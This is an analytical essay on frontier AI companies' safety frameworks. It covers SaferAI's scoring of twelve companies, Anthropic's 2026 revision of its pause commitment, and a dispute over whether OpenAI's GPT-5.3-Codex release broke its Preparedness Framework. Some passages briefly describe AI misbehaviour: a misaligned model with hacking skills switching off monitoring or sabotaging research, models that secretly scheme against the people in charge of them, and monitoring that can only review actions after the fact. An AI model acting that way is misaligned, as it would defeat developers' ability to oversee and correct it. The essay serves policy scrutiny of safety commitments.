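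But the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is wrong, or at least doesn't fit this definition. It is 28%, the same as OpenAI's score, which would be possible only if no other company had scored higher than OpenAI on any criterion in the dimension. Several did. G42 scored 90% for describing how secure a model must be at each level of ability, while OpenAI scored 10%. Meta scored higher than OpenAI on risk tolerance. The true ceiling must therefore be above 28%, and the overall ceiling above 51%. If the right figure for the dimension were 40%, for example, the overall ceiling would be 54%.

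This affects one of the study's interpretations. In governance, the ceiling is 55 points above the median, and the researchers suggest that good practices exist but few companies adopt them. In risk analysis and evaluation, the reported difference is only 11 points, and they suggest that good practices may not exist yet. The published figures exaggerate this contrast, but it is still plausible, because banks have had risk committees for decades, while nobody has long experience of estimating the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe.

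### What the frameworks leave out

None of the twelve companies commits to a process for finding kinds of risk it hasn't already thought of. Eight scored 0% on this, and the other four scored 10% for passing mentions of "emerging risks" or something similar. The frameworks concentrate on a few familiar dangers, mostly weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that tests for only those could miss a new danger until someone gets hurt. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did better than the current one. It set up a dedicated workstream for new categories of risk and warned that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

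The companies are also vague about how much risk they would accept. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. Both definitions are fairly precise about severity, but neither company gives a probability. A one-in-ten chance of killing thousands of people is a very different risk from a one-in-a-million chance, and OpenAI does not say in its framework which it would tolerate.

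Most of the companies word their frameworks so that they can decide at the time whether to stop. None scored more than 50% for a policy of halting development when safeguards prove inadequate. xAI was one of four companies to get 50%, for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". That score seems generous, since xAI's sentence most naturally refers to switching off a product already in use rather than halting development, and METR counted xAI among the companies with no condition for halting development.

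Several companies also judge their own risks against those of their competitors. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic said that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without them, since its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under such clauses, if one company relaxes its safeguards, a second company's extra risk looks smaller, so it may relax its own, which may lead others to do the same. The Frontier Model Forum has objected that fixed standards would put careful companies at a disadvantage when others ignore them, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the companies may need some way to coordinate.

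The plans for loss of control are the least developed part of risk treatment. The median score was 6%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 30%. OpenAI lists properties that would make a misaligned model safer, such as being unable to carry out tasks on its own, but gives no measurements for deciding whether a model has them. Anthropic commits to developing an "affirmative case" that its models are safe but gives no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind says it is researching the problem. Companies can hardly be expected to describe a solution that nobody has found, but they could say what they will do if they build a dangerous model before finding one.

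Finally, few of the companies describe anyone with the independence to challenge a decision. Anthropic is the only one with something close to an executive risk officer. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, give a clear role to a board committee, and seven companies say nothing about internal audit of AI risk. G42 promises annual external audits. Anthropic promises roughly annual reviews by a third party, but these cover only whether it followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards work.

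All twelve companies scored 0% on one criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. This commitment would take little effort to make. A company that hires evaluators but keeps the right to suppress their report can publicise good results and withhold bad ones.

### Promises that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them, which made it possible to compare versions line by line.

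xAI's draft from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and it committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. The promise of external testing had gone too, and xAI said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. The draft had also committed xAI to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and in the final version this became "we may notify". The framework still has some numbers in it, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found quantitative thresholds there in 2026, but xAI had removed the ones that its own model had just crossed.

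Google DeepMind made several similar changes in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had referred to a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, and now refers to the vaguer "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils that oversee the policy with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and it allows the company to consider competitors' risks when deciding whether to release a model.

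Such edits don't prove that either company became less careful. A company may simplify a public document while improving its internal practices, or it may discover that a threshold was badly chosen. Neither company explained its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell what had happened. Stelling and colleagues recommend publishing a log of changes with the reason for each one. They point out that Anthropic explained its reasons at length when it dropped a promise to pause in its February 2026 policy, which the study did not score.

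Most of SaferAI's other suggestions are for companies to adopt what a competitor already does. Google DeepMind could appoint a risk officer like Anthropic's. xAI, which scored 0% for describing its information security, could follow Amazon, which spends nearly three pages on the subject and names its encryption standards. OpenAI has a whistleblowing policy, but its framework doesn't promise to protect employees from retaliation, and it could borrow wording for this from Anthropic's framework. None of these changes requires new research. Setting a numerical risk tolerance is much harder, because the company first needs a believable way to estimate the risk.

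### What the percentages measure

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which they say may differ from what the companies do. For example, xAI scored 75% for committing to publish information about its risks, and 50% for having leadership that takes risk seriously, partly because it wrote that "xAI seriously considers safety and security". Yet xAI released Grok 4 without the system card that its framework had promised. Scores can also be too low, as in the AI Safety Index, because a company with excellent security may write little about it. The researchers reply that companies should document these practices publicly. They accept that detailed promises create legal exposure, but see that exposure as part of what makes a framework useful.

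SaferAI also says it checked whether a company has a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold but set it so high that no model would reach it in time. Or it could promise an external audit and hire an incompetent auditor. But on SaferAI's scale, a score of 90%, for example, means that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", which nobody can establish by reading a policy. Such definitions may have misled people. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

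*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. On SaferAI's scale, which favours firm wording, a company loses points for replacing an empty "we will" with an honest "we may". This is a reasonable criticism of the score as a measure of candour, but SaferAI set out to measure whether a framework gives the public something to hold the company to, and an honest "we may" does not.

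The level of the scores depends heavily on the benchmark. An earlier rapid review of company policies on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58%, while SaferAI gave them 34% and 18%. The two reviews used different documents and criteria, so the lower scores don't mean that either company became worse. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard, based on industries that learned from decades of accidents, and its researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The scores are more useful for comparing companies, or for finding a particular missing promise, than for measuring how much of the risk a company has dealt with.

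A low score can also reflect a disagreement about which risks matter. According to METR, NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in specific areas of use rather than catastrophic risks in their frameworks. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, explicitly leaves out nuclear risks and AI that replicates itself because it considers the research on them immature. That position earns little credit under SaferAI's criteria.

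Work by SaferAI's own researchers partly supports Cohere's complaint about immature methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list what the field still has to work out before it can estimate these risks rigorously, including how to structure and validate the models. Several of its authors are from SaferAI, including Malcolm Murray, who also co-wrote the scoring study. If experts can't yet calculate the probability of a catastrophe, a company that published one might only be inventing a number. Even an invented number has some value, because critics could then argue about it, but companies have a better excuse for not publishing a probability than for having no internal auditor.

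### Grading a framework that SaferAI helped to write

G42's framework, which SaferAI had helped write, finished third. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's contribution in footnotes, but they don't say what it was or whether the people who had worked on the framework also scored it.

G42's third place could have come about without favouritism. An organisation that helps to write a policy will include the features it believes in, so the policy will do well on a test of those features even if the scoring is fair. Others can check the result against the published quotations. For example, G42 scored 90% for having a risk committee, based on a named board that includes its head of technology risk and its general counsel. No other company scored more than 25% on this measure.

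The more important effect may be on the peer ceiling, because G42 had the highest score on several criteria, including those for a risk committee and external audits. On these criteria, the ceiling partly reflects what one company was willing to write with SaferAI's help, so it is weaker evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same. Of the 65 highest scores, 24 came from companies other than the five that the researchers count as leading in capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The researchers suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises, since they are less likely to have to keep them soon.

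SaferAI has since worked on Google DeepMind's safety documents. In July 2026, two months before it published the paper by Jackson and colleagues, it released a paper on an external review of one of Google DeepMind's safety cases, a structured argument that the company's models cannot scheme, or secretly work against the people in charge of them. Henry Papadatos co-wrote both that paper and the scoring study. Such work gives SaferAI expertise it could hardly get otherwise, but it also means SaferAI should disclose the relationship when it next rates the company, as it did with G42.

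### Why AI Lab Watch ranks Meta lower

SaferAI placed Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind had 20% overall and Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute also grades Google DeepMind well above Meta.

Most of the difference comes from what each scorer looked at. AI Lab Watch covers a company's conduct more broadly, including its safety research and system cards. In July 2025, it gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear soon and 13% for sharing information about risks, and gave Meta 0% for both (Stein-Perlman, 2025). SaferAI counts Google DeepMind's research only if the framework commits the company to it.

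Meta's published framework is more detailed than Google DeepMind's. It describes particular catastrophes and how a model might contribute to them. In one scenario, an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help, and Meta names the hacking abilities this would take. Meta also makes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind writes that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". So the two rankings are compatible, and AI Lab Watch is probably the better guide to which company does more for safety.

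The one-point difference on SaferAI's scale means very little. A criterion of average weight makes up about 1.5% of the total, so raising a company's score on one such criterion from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points. Three such changes would put Google DeepMind ahead, and the researchers admit that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp.

### How the ratings have changed since 2024

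SaferAI's first edition, in October 2024, graded six companies out of five. SaferAI introduced the system in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, which required a score above 4 for "strong" risk management, and no company came close. TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported that Anthropic scored highest and xAI scored 0.

The second edition, in July 2025, introduced the present 65 criteria. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) recorded that Meta rose from 14% to 22%. Meta had published its first framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul, and SaferAI had meanwhile stopped counting other documents. Either change could account for the rise, so it may not have been a response to criticism.

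The scores changed little between July 2025 and the full study. Anthropic's fell from 35% to 34%, but the study scored its May 2025 policy, which was already in force in July, so the drop probably reflects a change in the scoring. The peer ceiling fell from 53%, as quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, to 51%. Part of that fall may reflect changes in the frameworks themselves, since xAI and Google DeepMind removed several of their more specific commitments in the same period.

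Some of the study's scores are out of date. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that five companies had updated their frameworks. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy it has since replaced, and Google DeepMind's 20% was for a version it revised in April 2026.

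## The dispute over Anthropic's 2026 change to its pause commitment

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, replacing the policy that had earned the company SaferAI's top score. Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to pause if a dangerous model's safeguards aren't ready. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the promise. Some of the company's harshest critics don't want it restored because they think it was unworkable from the start, but they still think Anthropic should be held accountable for making it.

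### What Anthropic had promised

From 2023, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, includes tighter security for the model weights and filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. If a model was about to cross a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have the next set of safeguards ready or wait.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's original wording, "we commit to pause", which covered training, release or both if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

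The promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent catastrophe. The second version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

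### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. The industry recommendation is much more demanding once AI can dramatically speed up AI research. A developer should then make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security close to RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop state hackers from stealing the model's weights.

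At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, test its models for misalignment, improve its search for jailbreaks and report the results to an outside reviewer. It doesn't promise to meet the industry standard before it continues.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. Both situations involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in February as models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year.

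| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | The required safeguards aren't ready for a model's abilities | Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one; or it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained |
| When it may continue | The safeguards are ready | It can show that the risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead; or it has matched its competitors' level of safety |
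| If a careless competitor is close | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | Anthropic has no duty to delay |
| Security against state hackers | Required at a higher level, though never fully defined | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Thresholds for automated AI research | A model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job; at the next level, it could dramatically accelerate progress | A model could compress two years of progress into one |

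The third row matters most because several companies now build models of similar ability, and at least one of them will probably have weak safeguards. In that situation, neither of the new duties applies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes the difference as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

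In exchange, Anthropic promised more information. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it decided to proceed. If that explanation relies heavily on competitors being dangerous too, it must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. An outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

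Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, a statement of intent that nobody could show Anthropic had broken. Version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. Version 3.3 narrowed the definition of help with novel biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) changed the threshold for automated research. Models now reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a year's progress normally multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, the doubled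 pace would multiply it by about 81. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

### Why Anthropic says it cannot stop alone

The total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace of development. The company that stopped loses money, staff and influence, so it can do less safety research and governments have less reason to listen to it. Anthropic therefore thinks a lone pause could leave the world more dangerous. It conceded in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

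The argument depends on how much the other developers' risk rises when one stops, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one stops and the others don't change, this falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. But if the remaining four race for its customers and their risk rises to 2.5% each, the total is back to about 9.6%, and the world has also lost the fifth developer's safety research.

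Nobody knows the real numbers, and small changes to them reverse the conclusion. If the company that pauses has the most dangerous models, its pause removes much more than a fifth of the risk. If its competitors slow down in response, the total risk falls further. The argument is therefore strongest for a company in the middle of the field and weakest for the leader, which is presumably why Anthropic kept a duty to delay when it has a clear lead. However, that duty may seldom apply, because it requires clear evidence that a leader with close competitors doesn't have.

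Anthropic (2026) also attributed the change to capability thresholds, which had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more capable models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence that it found unclear itself was unlikely to persuade them.

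The higher levels might also have been impossible to reach. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that its top standard, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to pass, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. The old rules also gave a company a strong reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, even if one had been, because it would then have to pause.

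I find the argument about incentives the most convincing because it applies even to a company that wants to keep its word. But it is an argument against letting a company judge its own thresholds, and Anthropic could also have responded by having someone else judge them.

### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Critics mostly accept that the old policy was unworkable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz thanked the company for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking its word later. The critics complain that some people chose jobs at Anthropic, or defended the company, because they relied on its promise to stop if it had to.

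Anthropic's staff had encouraged that belief. When someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read it. Habryka recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. He wrote this in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic.

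Hubinger answered that he had said the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. This is a weak defence, because a company that can move a line whenever it would have to stop has not committed itself to stopping, and a reader in 2023 would have taken "we commit to pause" to mean more than that. Karnofsky's defence is better. His earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses and presented regulation, rather than voluntary pauses, as the goal. He also asked for specifics about who had promised what to whom. But he calls the old language an "implied" commitment, so he and Habryka disagree partly about how much Anthropic was responsible for the implication.

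The timing helps the critics, because the pledge was close to binding when Anthropic changed it. Around that time, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do an entry-level researcher's whole job with modest improvements to the software around it. Five of them did not initially choose the lowest answer, "unlikely". If a model crossed this threshold, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic followed up with the five and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The pledge had therefore not formally begun to bind, but Anthropic had to rely on a small staff survey to establish this.

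GovAI's researchers worried at first that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They ended up more positive, partly because they had never expected the company to pause and it had not weakened any safeguard already in use. They also expected the new reports to make up for some of what was lost by weakening the commitment. They still worry that competitors will copy the weaker commitment without publishing similar reports.

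They also argued that if, as Anthropic said, no company can safely pause alone, then only regulation can solve the problem, and Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it had. They added that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else. GovAI suggested setting minimum staffing or spending for the safety goals and requiring board approval before releasing especially capable models.

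### Can reports replace a pause?

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's first Risk Report, although the policy did not yet require a review. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so its case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

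The survey had serious flaws. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer available covered any probability under 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic also counted an employee who never directly answered the question as a "no". METR based its conclusion on other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

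The second report, in August, contained more bad news. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters. Publishing these findings suggests that Anthropic was not only trying to look good.

METR reviewed the August report too, this time with access to a private version. Anthropic had written publicly that AI progress had accelerated by less than the threshold factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. The public statement was true but gave readers no idea how close the company was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the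 risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

Outside review can therefore correct a company's account in important ways, but it gives the reviewer no power over the company's decision, which still belongs to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. During the first review, Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it requested no redactions. GovAI expects that a company that reported unacceptable risk but released the model anyway would get less attention than one that paused, because the expense of pausing makes the warning believable.

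The Roadmap has a similar limitation. One of Anthropic's goals was to find jailbreaks better than all the participants in its public bug bounties combined, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This is real progress on an important safeguard, but Anthropic both chose the goal and assessed the result. A company that missed such a goal would be somewhat embarrassed but could still release its next model.

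### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Outsiders can't check the forecasts for future models because, according to METR, Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing them.

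This was the closest thing so far to a test of the change. The threshold derives from the old one for dramatic acceleration, which would have required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards or, unless it used its exception, to pause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic had to pursue its security and monitoring projects and submit to outside review, but with OpenAI and Google DeepMind close behind, it had no evident duty to delay anything.

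Even after changing its commitment, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks on 30 November to develop better protections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could continue if progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The old commitment covered training as well as release.

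The six-week delay is some evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down without a binding rule. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost. The delay probably doesn't qualify, because it was short and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. The delay came amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers and advocates, so public pressure may have led Anthropic to do something its policy no longer required, though pressure is less predictable than a rule.

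Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Outsiders cannot tell from either position what evidence would make the company stop.

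### Pause terms at other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all name conditions under which they would stop developing a model, but each also allows itself to take competitors into account. OpenAI's exception is the closest to Anthropic's old one. Its April 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than that competitor, so its exception is narrower than Anthropic's was.

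SaferAI's researchers noticed that Google DeepMind may also take competitors' risks into account before a release. Meta would stop developing a model at its highest risk level, but its "uniquely enable" condition limits that promise. If a competitor already offered the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model had not reached that level.

Anthropic's new duty to match safe competitors does little to stop such clauses from weakening one another, because it applies only when all the relevant competitors are already safe.

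### Telling an honest revision from a retreat

Outsiders can check whether a company explained a change, whether it made the change before or after the rule became inconvenient, and whether the new promise is as easy to test as the old one, though they can't see the company's motives. Anthropic does well on explanation, and much better than xAI, which gave no reasons for dropping its thresholds. Anthropic publishes a log of changes with reasons, which SaferAI's researchers asked companies for, along with marked-up comparisons of each later revision of version 3.

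The evidence on timing is mixed. Anthropic changed the policy before it declared that any model had crossed the relevant threshold, but by then it was already hard to rule out that its models had. The new promise is clearly harder to test. Anyone could have noticed if Anthropic released a model without the required safeguards, but only Anthropic can decide whether it has "clear evidence" about its competitors' plans. I would call the change an honest retreat, because the company was open about its reasons but promised less.

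Some of the later edits made the policy stricter, such as one that let the Trust demand a review, but another loosened it. Anthropic used to promise unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Those reasons are plausible, but fewer employees can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

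A pause trigger that a company can't rewrite has to come from a law or a contract. The Future of Life Institute recommends restoring the old pledge, which would give Anthropic a stronger reason to keep it, but Anthropic could remove it again. A pledge in the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily be enforceable under SB 53, because Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

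Hubinger now says that people should put less weight on policies like Anthropic's. He had always expected them to work by becoming regulation, and by early 2026 he considered that extremely unlikely. Anthropic has since moved closer to asking for binding limits. Amodei's November essay outlines legislation that would include outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

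## The Midas Project's allegations that OpenAI broke its own framework

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accuses OpenAI of breaking promises that were still in place, whereas Anthropic changed its pledge before it had to act on it. The group made this accusation in February 2026 about a coding model, in July about the models behind a security breach, and in September about OpenAI's newest releases. SB 53 had come into force in January 2026, so a large developer that didn't follow its own safety framework risked a fine, and the February case looked like the first test of the law.

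The Midas Project works mainly from documents. It uses a website called Watchtower to track changes to companies' safety policies, compares the policies with the system cards of new models, and asks the companies about apparent breaches. It cannot require companies to provide internal evidence. OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025 in a separate lawsuit.

The method works best when a promise is precise. xAI, for example, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. People can therefore dispute what a rule covers even when it sets a numerical threshold, and the OpenAI rule at issue in February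 didn't set one.

### The February release

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February. According to Goldman's *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (2026), the company believed it had finally pulled ahead in AI coding. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that currently limits cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful security flaws.

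OpenAI wasn't certain that the model could do either. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. In one of them, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios in simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI considers such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, but it applied the rating as a precaution because it could no longer rule High out.

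When a model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires tighter security, safeguards against misuse by customers, and work on better cyberdefence. A clause that was later disputed also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", and cites an appendix on how to meet the standard. A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might use them against its own developer, for example by switching off monitoring or sabotaging research.

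OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse at length but had much less to report on misalignment. It had started monitoring models used inside the company five months earlier, and now covered all internal use of Codex through standard software. But this monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed the model's actions afterwards and could not block them. OpenAI conceded that it would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document that is supposed to show that the company's safeguards are good enough.

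The two sides barely disagreed about what OpenAI had in place, but The Midas Project said the framework required more. OpenAI said in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human direction, the company said. A spokesperson said OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

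### Two readings of one clause

| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the safeguards apply | A model is High for cybersecurity and in large-scale internal use | The same, but only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| Support in the framework | The list of required safeguards has no condition about autonomy | The neighbouring description of the risk refers to cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
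| Main weakness | It may require safeguards against a danger that hardly exists without autonomy | The condition is missing from the requirement itself |
| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI broke its framework | OpenAI owed no further safeguards |

OpenAI's reading has more support than its critics acknowledged. The framework pairs each dangerous ability with a risk and with safeguards against that risk. A model that can't run a long operation by itself probably can't escape OpenAI's control, so there is less for the safeguards to prevent. In a separate list of less well understood risks, OpenAI also proposed requiring a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category.

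Outsiders had noticed the ambiguity well before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an AI Lab Watch commentary on the April 2025 text, concluded that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. But it called the framework unclear on this and suggested that long-range autonomy might be the crucial ability. The commentary is otherwise very critical of OpenAI, so it is good evidence that the confusion was real.

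But on balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better, for two reasons. The separate list already covers every category, so if autonomy were always necessary, the extra line under cybersecurity would add almost nothing. More importantly, the appendix cited in the disputed line lists a lack of autonomy as one of five claims that OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI can easily satisfy the requirement for a model without autonomy, but still has to make the case with evidence.

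Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, went further and said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. That seems too strong, given that AI Lab Watch had struggled with the same passage. The Midas Project made a better argument, that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. Instead, the company published its interpretation in the system card on the day of the release, and a rule does little to restrain a company that can resolve every doubt in its own favour when the rule would apply.

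### Why the autonomy tests mattered

On OpenAI's reading, the case depends entirely on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to cause a severe threat, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and no threshold. It relied on its own experts' judgement and on proxies such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes command-line tasks.

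A proxy is useful only if it tracks the ability that matters. A model might do badly on command-line tasks because of small technical errors, yet still sustain a long attack by retrying whenever something fails. Another model might do well on every task but lose track of its goal after a day. Unless someone has compared the proxy with real long operations, neither result is strong evidence about autonomy.

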